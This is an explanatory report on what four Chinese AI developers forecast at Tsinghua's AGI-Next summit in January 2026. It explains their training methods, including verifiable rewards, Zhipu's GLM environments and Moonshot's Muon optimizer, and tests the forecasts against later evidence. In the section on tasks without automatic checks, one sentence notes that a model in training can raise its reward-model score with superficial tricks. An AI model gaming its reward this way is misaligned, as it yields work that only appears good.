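# What Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin, Lin Junyang and Yao Shunyu forecast for AI at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026

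## The January 2026 summit, its speakers and the records of it

AGI-Next was a conference on the future of artificial intelligence held at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The name refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and to the question of what comes after today's training methods. The main speakers came from four leading Chinese developers of AI models: Tang Jie from Zhipu, Yang Zhilin from Moonshot AI, Lin Junyang from Alibaba and Yao Shunyu from Tencent. They did not share a definition of AGI. Lin, for example, described it as solving the rare problems for which a user can find no help anywhere else.

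Accounts differ slightly on who hosted the event. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), an English translation of much of the day, names Tsinghua and Zhipu as joint hosts. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) names the university's Beijing Key Laboratory for Foundation Models as the host. Tang, who brought the speakers together, has ties to both Tsinghua, where he is a professor, and Zhipu, which he founded.

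Tang, Yang Zhilin and Lin each gave a talk. ChinaTalk's introduction lists Yao as a fourth keynote speaker, but the transcript beneath it has no talk by him, only his answers on the panel, which he joined remotely. The other panellists were Tang, Lin and Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who works on federated learning (training a shared model across institutions that do not share their data). Yang Zhilin was not on the panel. Li Guangmi, an investor, moderated and asked about how AI companies were starting to specialise, the next training paradigm, agents, and China's chances of leading the field. Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua computer scientist, gave the closing remarks.

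The summit came at a good moment for Chinese AI. A year earlier the Hangzhou company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, and Luna Lin (2026), in *Inside China's buzzing AI scene year after DeepSeek shock*, describes how a cheap system that performed about as well as ChatGPT upended assumptions of American dominance. Zhipu had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange two days before the summit. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it, called this the first listing of a large-model developer anywhere. DeepSeek, which had done most to change opinion of Chinese AI, did not attend, so the summit's forecasts do not include its views. The Chinese blogger behind ChinaTalk's source text joked that it was absent "for reasons everyone knows", which the translators took to mean that its staff were busy finishing a new model. Fortune (2026) reported in April that developers were still waiting for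 DeepSeek's V4.

### The four speakers

Tang Jie has been at Tsinghua for about twenty years. His first large project there was AMiner, a search and analysis platform for academic papers. In 2019 his laboratory was doing well in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, both ways of working with data about how things are connected, but he paused that work and moved almost everyone to large models. Zhipu grew out of the university's research the same year. Tang is its chief scientist, and its models are called GLM, for General Language Model. According to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026), he told staff on the day of the listing that GLM-5 was coming soon and that the company would set up a new research laboratory. GLM-5 was on sale by mid-February. In July he wrote to staff again about four "engines" for the next two years, according to ITBear's *智谱创始人唐杰内部信*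 (2026). By late November the company, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, had reached GLM-5.4. Willison noted a change in that model's basic architecture in *111 posts tagged "ai-in-china"* (2026).

Yang Zhilin is the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, whose chatbot and models are both called Kimi. At the summit he talked mostly about Kimi K2, a 2025 model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the design of its successor. Moonshot released an update, K2.5, on 26 January, just over two weeks after the summit. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* describes it as strong in both coding and vision. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn. Willison (2026), in *110 posts tagged "ai-in-china"*, reports that on Moonshot's own tests it was roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the leading American models.

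Lin Junyang, whom English-language media often call Justin Lin, was the technical lead for Qwen, Alibaba's model family. His team had been publishing models in many sizes for anyone to download since August 2023, and it also served Alibaba's cloud customers. The team released Qwen 3.5 in February, on the eve of the Lunar New Year. Lin reportedly left Alibaba in March 2026. His remarks are good evidence of his views as Qwen's technical lead in January, but weaker evidence of Alibaba's plans since then.

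Yao Shunyu had come to Tencent from OpenAI, and the summit was his first public appearance in the new job. The Standard's *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents* gives his title as chief AI scientist in the office of the chief executive and president. Tencent's model family is Hunyuan, and its public chatbot is Yuanbao. Since he was new, Yao talked more about what he had seen in Silicon Valley and what he wanted to try at Tencent than about anything he had already built there. Another AI researcher named Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training, worked at Anthropic and then moved to Google DeepMind. The two men are easy to confuse in search results, but only Tencent's Yao spoke at AGI-Next.

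### How developers build a language model

The speakers assumed that their audience knew how a language model is trained. In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 1.39 when *p* is 0.25, about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 1. The average penalty is called the "loss", and training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. The model learns facts and grammar, which nobody programs in, because they help it predict the next token. Tang compared this stage to a child who reads and memorises a great deal before learning to reason.

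A pretrained model only continues text, so developers use post-training to teach it to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on examples of good responses, with the same next-token penalty as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward indicates how good they were. For several years the reward came mostly from human judgements. In the fuller text of his talk, Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), Tang says this was hard to scale up because the judgements are noisy and cover only a limited range of situations.

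Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with an automatic check. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a faulty program, and two of them pass the program's tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.25. Each success is therefore 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below it. In a common version of RLVR, training uses these differences to make the successful sequences of tokens more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need a reliable check and a large supply of hard tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

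Tang gave the example of GLM-4.5, which Zhipu released in July 2025. The model scored well on tests of coding and reasoning, but users soon asked it to build a playable copy of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single sentence, and the results were full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many real programming environments in which software could check the model's work, and trained on those together with supervised examples. Tang said that this improved its results on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix reported faults in real software projects. He acknowledged that while a computer can check whether a program runs, a person still has to judge whether a web page looks good. He also thought that developers were running out of tasks that are easy to check automatically.

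The stages also do not always follow one another in order. When Zhipu trained AutoGLM, a small model that operates a phone, it had little data to start from, and the model tended to settle into a narrow set of behaviors during reinforcement learning. The engineers kept going back to supervised examples to restore some variety. Tang said that training on so much phone use could also weaken some of the model's general language and reasoning ability.

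AutoGLM is an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools. It works in a loop in which the model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, the result goes back to the model as new text, and the model writes its next command. In Lin's example, a coding agent that opens a folder and reads the file names is already interacting with an environment. According to ChinaTalk's summary of Yang Zhilin's talk, Kimi K2 could continue such a loop for two or three hundred tool calls. Each result takes up room in the context, which is everything the model can take into account at once, so long tasks require models that can handle long texts.

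After a model is released, its parameters normally change only when the developer trains it again. Until then, it can use what a customer tells it only while the information is in its context, though a product can save notes and feed them back in later. With continual learning, a model would keep learning after release without losing what it could do before. This was one of the main candidates at the summit for the "next paradigm" after pretraining and reinforcement learning.

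### The transcripts and where they disagree

English readers have three long versions of the day, each useful for something different. ChinaTalk worked from a forty-page Chinese transcript by Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, and cut it to about half. Its translators often put the original Chinese phrase in brackets, which makes their version the best guide to wording. They also flag figures of speech, such as Li's remark that pretraining had yielded 70 to 80 percent of its gains, which they warned he did not mean as a statistic. But the cuts reduce Yang Zhilin's talk, which was full of formulas, to a short summary and leave out Lin's main answer on the next paradigm.

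Geopolitechs includes that answer, in which Lin argues that reinforcement learning is still at an early stage and that future models should act without waiting for a human prompt. Its post covers only the panel and is labelled a full transcript, but it reads more like a polished, shortened version. Yao's reply about autonomous learning, the speakers' loose term for models that improve from their own experience, takes up several paragraphs in ChinaTalk and a few sentences in Geopolitechs.

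The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI compiled the Wallstreetcn version, which is the longest and preserves much of the technical detail in Tang's talk. The translation is rough. It calls Zhipu "KNOWLEDGE ATLAS", which is at least part of the company's legal name, in the headline and in Tang's talk. It also mistakenly expands HLE, which stands for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, as "Human-Level Evaluation".

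Most of the differences in wording don't affect the meaning, but a few do. Li asked Yao about people who expected to see signs of autonomous learning in 2026. In ChinaTalk, Yao replies that "I think we'll see them in 2025", although he was speaking in January 2026. Geopolitechs has "we're already seeing early signs in 2025". Chinese verbs have no tense, and Yao's next sentence is about Cursor, a coding tool whose makers were already retraining their models on user data every few hours. He almost certainly meant that the signs had already appeared, and was describing the past year rather than making a prediction.

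The two versions of Lin's complaint about memory in AI products have nearly opposite meanings. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying "Calling my name every time doesn't actually make you seem very smart", which implies that the product remembers the user but uses that memory clumsily. Geopolitechs quotes him as saying "You still have to say your name every time", which implies that the product has forgotten the user. ChinaTalk's version fits better, because in both versions Lin has just said that current systems do recall past events.

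The two texts also differ on smaller points. Tang contrasted companies that had ten thousand graphics processors with universities that had one or none. ChinaTalk correctly calls this a ten-thousand-fold gap, while Geopolitechs calls it a thousandfold one. Lin credits an idea about researchers building products to people at DeepMind in one text and to people at Thinking Machines, an American start-up, in the other, and neither text makes clear which he meant.

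Summaries and news reports need more care than the transcripts because they tend to attribute one speaker's opinion to all of them. Du (2026), in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, a report for the financial news group Caixin, writes that the speakers agreed that chat products were nearing their limits. In the transcripts, mainly Tang argues this. Wallstreetcn's introduction attributes to "several core figures" a 20 percent ceiling on China's chances of leading the next paradigm. The number was Lin's, he gave it in answer to a question about the world's leading AI company, and Yao had just called the probability "quite high". Reports of Lin's figure also differ. Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", while both panel transcripts have 20. Du's article is still worth reading for Yang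 Zhilin's talk, which is recorded in little detail elsewhere. It reports that he quoted Steve Jobs on the need for "taste" and expected an agent with a designer's outlook to behave quite differently from one with a chief executive's.

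## Tang Jie: a new way of training models in 2026

Tang Jie told the panel he was "very confident" that 2026 would bring major innovations in how developers train models, and said a new paradigm would "definitely emerge" that year. He thought it might come from continual learning, memory or multimodal models. In the ChinaTalk and Wallstreetcn versions, he says he hopes Zhipu will find it but admits that it might not. In the Geopolitechs version, he expresses no such doubt and says he is working "to make sure we're the ones leading it".

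He never said what would count as a new paradigm, which makes the forecast hard to judge. He came closest in his talk, where he said he wanted a method that would let a machine scale up its own learning by choosing its training tasks and even its reward functions (the rules that turn a result into a score). RLVR doesn't do this, because engineers choose the tasks and write the checks. If any large gain in efficiency counts as a new paradigm, the forecast is much easier to meet.

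Tang was confident for two reasons. He thought that returns on existing methods were falling, and that fields tend to innovate when they have invested heavily and efficiency has become the bottleneck. He also thought that universities finally had enough graphics processors to join the search. Zhipu's own models are a good test of the claim about returns because the company published detailed accounts of how it trained them.

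### How Zhipu used verifiable rewards

In Tang's account, Zhipu turned to RLVR after GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, scored well on tests but produced a buggy *Plants vs. Zombies*. The model's technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), shows that the company started earlier. Zhipu's engineers had already trained GLM-4.5 on software tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub, using tests that a computer could run, and on web searches with known answers. The model solved 64.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people have checked for faulty tasks. GLM-4.5 had therefore been through RLVR before it produced the buggy game, and Zhipu afterwards added more environments that were closer to real work.

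A model can repair most of the faults in a benchmark and still fail to build a game, because a fault report comes with a working program around it. For the game, the model had to write the interface, the scoring and the logic behind them, and make them all work together. If a game has twenty connected parts and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the whole game works only about 36 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

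*GLM-5* (2026), the February report on the next major model, describes how Zhipu builds a programming environment. Each one starts with an "issue" from a real software project, which is a fault report or feature request, and the "pull request", the code change that dealt with it. Filters remove vague and low-quality pairs. An automatic pipeline then installs the project and the other software it needs, and works out how to run its tests. Tests that fail before the human programmer's change and pass after it show whether a new solution resolves the issue. Tests that pass both before and after show whether the solution has broken something else. During training, the model gets the issue and the unrepaired program, changes the code, and receives a reward if both kinds of test pass. Zhipu built more than 10,000 of these environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages.

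The reward then has to change the model. For reasoning tasks, Zhipu had GLM-5 make 32 attempts at each problem and scored every attempt against the rest of its group:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and A sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. If eight of the 32 attempts succeed, A is about 1.7 for each success. If only one succeeds, its A is about 5.6, so a rare success on a hard problem affects the model much more than a routine one. The engineers also limited how far a single update could shift the probability of any token, which prevents one lucky answer from changing the model too abruptly.

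Tang reported "notable progress" in coding and agent work by GLM-4.7, the current version at the time. Zhipu had also asked experienced engineers to judge its models on real programming jobs because, he said, users care about whether their programs run, not about scores. He doesn't say in any of the three transcripts that GLM-4.7 could build the game, so his example helps explain the change in training but is weak evidence that it worked. GLM-5 is stronger evidence, because it did about 20 percent better than GLM-4.7 on average across eight benchmarks.

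### The limits of checkable tasks

Tang thought that checkable tasks were running out, so he asked whether developers could move on to "semi-automated" checking, or even to tasks with no check at all. The *GLM-5* report, published about a month later, describes a partial response to this problem, as Zhipu had started to manufacture tasks. In one pipeline, a language model proposes command-line tasks, one agent builds each task with its tests, and another agent looks for mistakes and loopholes. In a second pipeline, an agent writes a task based on a web page about programming, runs an automatic check on the task and revises it until it passes. For search tasks, Zhipu linked facts from more than two million web pages into questions that take several steps to answer. It threw out any question that a model without search tools got right at least once in eight tries.

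That makes the shortage look less serious for code and search. It helps less with other kinds of work, because the new tasks are of types that computers could already check. Zhipu's way of choosing mathematics and science problems also requires a stronger model, so a company at the front of the field could not use it. Zhipu looked for problems that GLM-4.7 almost never solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could.

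For tasks with no reliable automatic check, including much writing and conversation, Zhipu combined several imperfect ones. Fixed rules are precise but cover little. A reward model, trained to predict a score, gives steady results, but the model in training can learn to raise its score with superficial tricks. A language model used as a judge is harder to trick but less consistent. The engineers also added answers by human experts, because training only on a model's own writing made it wordy and formulaic. They came closest to semi-automated checking with slides. The agent writes each slide as web code, and software displays it and checks the layout. This can catch text that runs off the edge, but Tang said a person was still needed to judge whether the slide looks good.

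The other limit he described was that reinforcement learning tends to settle into a narrow set of behaviors, which he had seen in the phone agent AutoGLM. Zhipu's engineers had the same problem with their large models. According to *GLM-4.5*, the model's choices became more concentrated as training went on, so it explored less. One remedy was to raise the "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, doubling the temperature changes them to 75 and 25 percent. The engineers raised it when rewards levelled off, and chose the highest setting that lowered performance on a separate set of problems by no more than 1 percent.

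For agents, their method was closer to the one Tang described for AutoGLM. When reinforcement learning stopped improving the model, they used the improved model's answers as supervised examples to train a better starting model, then began reinforcement learning again on harder tasks.

Zhipu trained GLM-5 first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and then on general conversation, but later stages could weaken what the model had learned in earlier ones. Zhipu therefore added a final stage that used earlier versions of the model as teachers. For each token in an answer the model wrote, the training signal was ln(teacher's probability / model's probability). If the teacher gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the model gave it 0.2, the signal was ln 2, or about 0.69, and training made the token more likely. If the probabilities were reversed, the signal was negative and training made the token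 less likely. This recovered the older skills quickly, but it was another stage to build and pay for. Tang's complaint about returns was partly about that kind of expense, since each new idea seemed to mean retraining the base model and then repeating the reinforcement learning.

### Intelligence efficiency

As a remedy, Tang proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", which ChinaTalk translates as "how much incremental intelligence we get per unit of investment". His example was training data, which he said had grown from perhaps 10 terabytes in early 2025 to 30, and could grow to 100. At that size, he said, a developer might spend one or two billion (only Geopolitechs specifies dollars) and get very little back.

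The terabytes are probably a slip in the speech or the transcripts. Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens and GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion, while 30 terabytes of ordinary text is roughly 10 trillion tokens or fewer. Tang probably meant 10, 30 and 100 trillion tokens, which would leave the ratios unchanged.

He didn't give a curve, so the following one is an assumption, chosen only to show how the argument works:

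loss = 1.70 + 0.50 × (D / 10)^−0.3

D is the amount of data in terabytes. The 1.70 is the part of text that no model can predict, and the rest shrinks as the data grows, quickly at first and then slowly. Researchers often fit curves of this shape to real training runs. Suppose also that the model stays the same size and training costs $10 million per terabyte.

| Data | Loss | Improvement | Extra cost | Improvement per $100 million |
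|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TB | 2.20 | | | |
| 30 TB | 2.06 | 0.14 | $200 million | 0.070 |
| 100 TB | 1.95 | 0.11 | $700 million | 0.016 |

The second step still improves the model, but each dollar buys less than a quarter of the improvement it bought in the first. Suppose a new training method makes 30 terabytes as useful as 60 were with the old one. The loss then falls to about 1.99 with no extra data. That drop is more than three-fifths of the improvement from 30 to 100 terabytes, without spending the $700 million. This is why Tang expected falling returns to push researchers towards new methods.

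Zhipu had small examples of its own. When preparing supervised examples for GLM-4.5, its engineers dropped the half of the prompts that produced the shortest answers, and results in mathematics and science improved by 2 to 4 percent. For GLM-5, they adopted DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less computation. They adapted the nearly finished model to it with 20 billion more training tokens, less than a thousandth of the total, instead of starting again.

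The weak point in Tang's measure is the word "intelligence", because loss is easy to measure but isn't what customers pay for. An agent that must take 100 steps in a row without a mistake finishes about 13 percent of its tasks if it gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and about 37 percent if it gets each step right 99 percent of the time. A developer can therefore see falling returns in loss and rising returns in useful results at the same time. Lin similarly said on the panel that a small improvement in coding could create a lot of productive value. Yao saw no slowdown in products for businesses, where he thought larger pretraining and careful post-training on real tasks would keep adding value without much radical innovation. Tang's argument is strongest for a company paying for the next pretraining run, and weaker for one deciding whether customers will pay for a slightly more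 reliable agent.

### Scaling the known and the unknown

Tang wanted developers to keep scaling, although he called it effective but lazy. He distinguished scaling the known, which means adding more data and computing power to methods that already work, in order to find their ceiling, from scaling the unknown, which means looking for methods that nobody has defined yet. Zhipu planned to do both in 2026, and its priorities for scaling the unknown included new model architectures. Tang also thought 2026 would probably be a breakthrough year for AI in science. He based this forecast on how much existing abilities had already improved, not on a new paradigm.

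GLM-5 belongs mostly on the known side. It has 744 billion parameters, roughly double GLM-4.5's 355 billion, but uses only 40 billion for any one token, up from 32 billion. Under the common rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 4.4 × 10^24 operations for GLM-4.5 and 6.8 × 10^24 for GLM-5, an increase of a little over half. The rest of the work went into data, reinforcement learning and more efficient ways of running both. For example, coding attempts vary greatly in length, and in a simple setup most of the processors sit idle until the slowest attempt ends. Zhipu had one group of processors produce attempts continuously while another updated the model, and discarded attempts from versions too far out of date. The recipe is still pretraining, supervised examples and reinforcement learning, though Zhipu calls the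 result a "paradigm shift" in its report.

Tang saw universities as places to explore the unknown. He thought that industry, which once had ten thousand times as many graphics processors as universities, now had perhaps ten times as many, and that professors in China and Silicon Valley were now working on architectures and continual learning. Yang Qiang, the other academic on the panel, also wanted universities to take on questions that companies had no time for, such as how capable a system can become with a fixed amount of computing power or energy, and how to divide that amount between training a model and running it.

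Tang gave no figures to support the tenfold gap, and it is too small to describe how far universities are behind the largest companies. *Our latest work*, a page from Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A tenth of that rate would be almost $4 billion a year, far more than a university can afford. The estimate is more believable if Tang was comparing a well-equipped laboratory with a research team inside a Chinese company.

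But his argument doesn't depend on universities matching the largest companies. When Zhipu's engineers compared ways of handling long texts with less computing, they ran the tests on a model with 9 billion parameters and trained each version on 190 billion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, one such test took about 1/670 of the computing used to pretrain GLM-5. A university with a modest cluster can do research on that scale, but it can't easily show that an idea still works in a model a hundred times larger, where many ideas fail. In Zhipu's own tests, some of the methods lost a lot of accuracy on long texts, and the method it finally used in GLM-5 came from another company.

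Li Guangmi, the moderator, agreed with Tang's conclusion but gave nearly the opposite reason. Tang saw pressure to innovate because money was buying less. Li said that computing power at every leading company was growing about tenfold a year, and that with more researchers running more experiments, one of them might suddenly break through. If Li is right, the next paradigm is more likely to come from the companies with the most processors than from a university.

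### Lin Junyang's case for the existing methods

Lin agreed that autonomous learning would be at the center of the next paradigm, but he disagreed with Tang about how much more the current one could achieve. In Geopolitechs, he says reinforcement learning was "still in its early days", nobody had yet given it all the computing power it could use, and the world's infrastructure was still limiting it. Tang thought that pushing it harder still brought gains, "but not that much".

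Lin also had a practical reason. Business customers used to ask his team how to train Qwen on their own examples, which were often poor. With reinforcement learning, he said, the team could start from a small set of questions without labelled answers, train the model a little and merge in the result. In his experience, this made a model's faults much easier to fix.

One experiment in *GLM-4.5* supports both Tang and Lin. Zhipu's engineers trained a small test model on moderately hard mathematics problems until its scores on a competition exam levelled off. They then switched to problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts but had solved at least once in 512, and the scores started to rise again. So the plateau came from the choice of problems, and the method could still improve the model, as Lin believed. But if a model solves a problem once in 512 tries and makes 32 attempts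 at a time, about 94 percent of the batches contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. Each further gain therefore takes more computation, which is close to what Tang said.

Lin's second hope was for models that think longer when people use them, which developers call test-time scaling. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can make several attempts and keep the best. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, and a reliable check can identify a correct answer, the chance of getting one from *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 20 percent chance per attempt, ten attempts give about an 89 percent chance of success. Without a reliable check, the user still has to find the right answer among the ten.

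Lin compared it to a person who can do something very difficult by working for 30 hours, and thought that OpenAI's "o" series of reasoning models showed that the approach worked. He also worried that longer contexts often made models "dumber". Zhipu's GLM-4.5 got steadily better at finding obscure facts on the web the longer it could browse, but GLM-5's accuracy fell considerably once its context grew beyond about 100,000 tokens. Zhipu's engineers therefore deleted the results of all but the last five searches and page visits, and GLM-5's score on the same kind of test rose from 55.3 to 62.0 percent. They didn't have to retrain the model, which suggests that people could still improve these systems by running them differently.

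A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer reasoning every time somebody asks a question. Tang also listed longer reasoning in his talk as one of three things to scale. The other two were data and model size, taken together, and the environments a model learns from. He and Lin therefore disagreed about how far the known methods could go and how soon they would need replacing.

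### What happened to returns in 2026

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, found that the cost of running AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. The short version, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the drop at about 725-fold.

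Cheaper hardware explains only part of this. Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI fell six times faster than the price of computing. If they are comparing rates of exponential decline, computing got about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and other changes, such as smaller models and better training, cut the price of AI more than eightfold each year on top of that. The falling price supports Lin's case as well as Tang's, because at a few hundredths of a cent per answer, a user can buy hundreds of attempts for what one cost in early 2025.

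But these figures measure the cost of matching a score that models have already reached, while Tang was worried about the cost of reaching a new one. The two can move in opposite directions. Developers can train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one, but the small model's low price then depends on the large model's expensive training run.

Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. It would be odd for them to increase spending this fast if both thought that scaling had stopped working, but this doesn't prove that the returns are good, since companies also buy processors to serve customers and keep up with rivals.

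This looks like better use of the old paradigms. Tang was right that efficiency would matter, at least for the cost of running models. But GLM-5 improved through a larger model, more data and more reinforcement learning, and neither Zhipu's report nor Epoch AI's price figures point to a new way of training. Lin's more cautious view has held up better so far. Some doubt remains because the leading American companies publish little about their training methods, and one of them may have found something it hasn't described. In Zhipu's published work, the nearest thing to a machine that sets its own training tasks is the agent that turned web pages into programming problems for GLM-5, but people still decided what a task should look like and supplied the check it had to pass.

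## Yang Zhilin: learning more from each token and handling longer texts

Tang Jie thought that each further round of pretraining brought smaller gains. Yang Zhilin, who spoke after him, wanted to make pretraining itself work better. In the Wallstreetcn transcript, the longest record of his talk, he starts from scaling laws, which describe the regular fall in a model's loss as developers add computing power, data and parameters. He said the internet holds a limited amount of good text, and the supply grows more slowly than models improve. Once a developer has used all of it, further progress depends on learning more from each token, which Yang called token efficiency. With a fixed stock of tokens, a more efficient method reaches a lower loss, so he saw efficiency as a way to raise the limit on what a model can do as well as to save money.

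His second aim was low loss deep into long texts, because an agent that works for hundreds of steps has to use everything it has read and done so far. He thought combining the two aims would produce the best agents.

Yang linked loss to agents by describing their work as a search. An agent asked to write the Linux operating system from scratch (the transcript has "Linearx") could in theory try every possible combination of tokens. Pretraining gives it a "prior", a sense of which combinations are worth trying. The arithmetic of loss supports this, because the probability that a model writes a particular text is e raised to minus the total loss on its tokens. If better pretraining lowers the loss by 0.05 on each token of a 100-token solution, the model becomes e^5, or about 148, times more likely to write that solution. Since reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing when every attempt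 fails, a small gain in pretraining can determine whether the later training works. But average loss is only a rough guide, because a model can get better at predicting ordinary text without getting better at predicting the few tokens that solve a hard problem.

Yang accepted that AGI might one day be possible with almost no prior, but he expected the route through pretraining to get there sooner.

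### What Transformers do better than LSTMs

To illustrate a better design, Yang cited what he called the earliest paper on scaling laws, which compared two kinds of neural network, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and must fit everything it has read into a fixed-size set of numbers, however long the text is. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps a record of every token in its context and can look back at any of them, a process called attention.

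In Yang's account, Transformers had a lower loss than LSTMs at every model size, but he was more interested in where the difference came from. Researchers can find out by averaging the loss at each token position across many texts. Over the first hundred tokens, the two models' losses were practically the same. After that, the LSTM's loss stopped improving, while the Transformer's kept falling as it had more text to draw on. Suppose a program defines a function near the top and uses it 5,000 tokens later. A model that can still use the definition might give the right next token a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22, while one that can't might give it 0.02, for a loss of 3.9.

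Yang concluded that an LSTM could translate a sentence but could never write a whole codebase. The transcript sometimes uses "token efficiency" for these curves as well, but that term refers to how much text a model needs during training, while the curves show how well a trained model uses the text it is given.

A low average loss late in a text doesn't guarantee that an agent will do well. Most tokens are easy to predict from the few before them, so a model can predict them well and still miss a crucial instruction.

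### Muon

Moonshot's main method for improving token efficiency was a new optimizer. At each step of training, software calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Most developers have used Adam, published in 2014, or its variant AdamW. Both set the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon, which Keller Jordan proposed in 2024, works on whole matrices, the tables of numbers that hold most of a model's parameters.

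Muon first combines the current gradient with those from earlier steps into a matrix M. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V hold the directions and Σ holds the strengths. Muon keeps the directions but makes the strengths nearly equal, so the change it applies is close to UVᵀ. For a square matrix, UVᵀ is orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect its input but doesn't stretch it more in one direction than another.

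Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Moonshot's report on the method, use an approximation called a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. They divide M by its overall size and then pass it five times through a formula that changes every strength x as follows:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

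If a matrix has two strengths, 10 and 0.1, the division turns them into about 1 and 0.01. The smaller one then goes from 0.01 to 0.034, 0.118, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. The larger one also ends at about 0.70, so two directions that differed by a factor of a hundred are now almost equally strong. Other strengths can end between about 0.7 and 1.2, which is why the result is only nearly orthogonal.

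Muon probably helps by giving rare patterns a larger share of the learning. Common patterns in text produce strong gradients in a few directions, which dominate the weight updates in ordinary gradient descent. Adam evens out the updates to individual parameters, but each direction spans many parameters, so Adam can't even out directions in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that the trained weights had strength spread more evenly across directions with Muon than with AdamW in over 90 percent of the matrices. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the even spread reduces the training needed.

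Yang called Muon a "second-order" optimizer, and ChinaTalk repeats the term. First-order methods use the gradient, the slope of the loss, while second-order methods also use curvature, or how that slope changes from place to place. The term has some basis, because the exact form of Muon's change is (MMᵀ)^(−1/2)M, and second-order methods also multiply the gradient by the inverse of a matrix. But Muon builds its matrix from gradients alone and never measures curvature. Liu and colleagues describe the method more precisely as steepest descent with a limit on how much the change can stretch any input. Under that limit, moving the full distance in every direction reduces the loss fastest.

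Moonshot had to add two things to Muon before it worked well on large models. The first was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step (the transcript's "VDK" is almost certainly a garbling of this). In a test with an 800-million-parameter model, plain Muon learned faster at first, but some weights grew too large. With weight decay, Muon ended with a lower loss than both plain Muon and AdamW. The second addition corrected for the shape of a matrix. Without it, Muon changes a typical entry of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix by about 0.031 and an entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by half as much, before the learning rate is applied. Liu and colleagues rescaled both figures to 0.2, which is close to the usual figure for AdamW, so they could reuse settings they had already tuned for AdamW.

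### Does Muon halve the training?

Yang said that Muon reached the same loss with 50 percent of the data. The claim comes from experiments on five pairs of models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues searched for the best AdamW settings at each size and fitted a curve to each optimizer's results. They found that Muon needed about 52 percent of the computation to match AdamW.

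In these experiments, both model size and the number of training tokens increased with the computing budget. Cutting the budget to 52 percent would therefore mean about 72 percent as many parameters and 72 percent as many tokens, rather than half the tokens. Moonshot AI nevertheless captions the same chart on its developer site as a doubling of "sample efficiency". The fitted curves are also slightly closer together at larger budgets, so the advantage might shrink as models grow, although the published figures are too rounded to show by how much.

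A more direct comparison used two copies of Moonlight, a model with about 16 billion parameters. Moonshot trained both on 1.2 trillion tokens, one with each optimizer.

| Test | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 49.2 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.8 | 45.0 |
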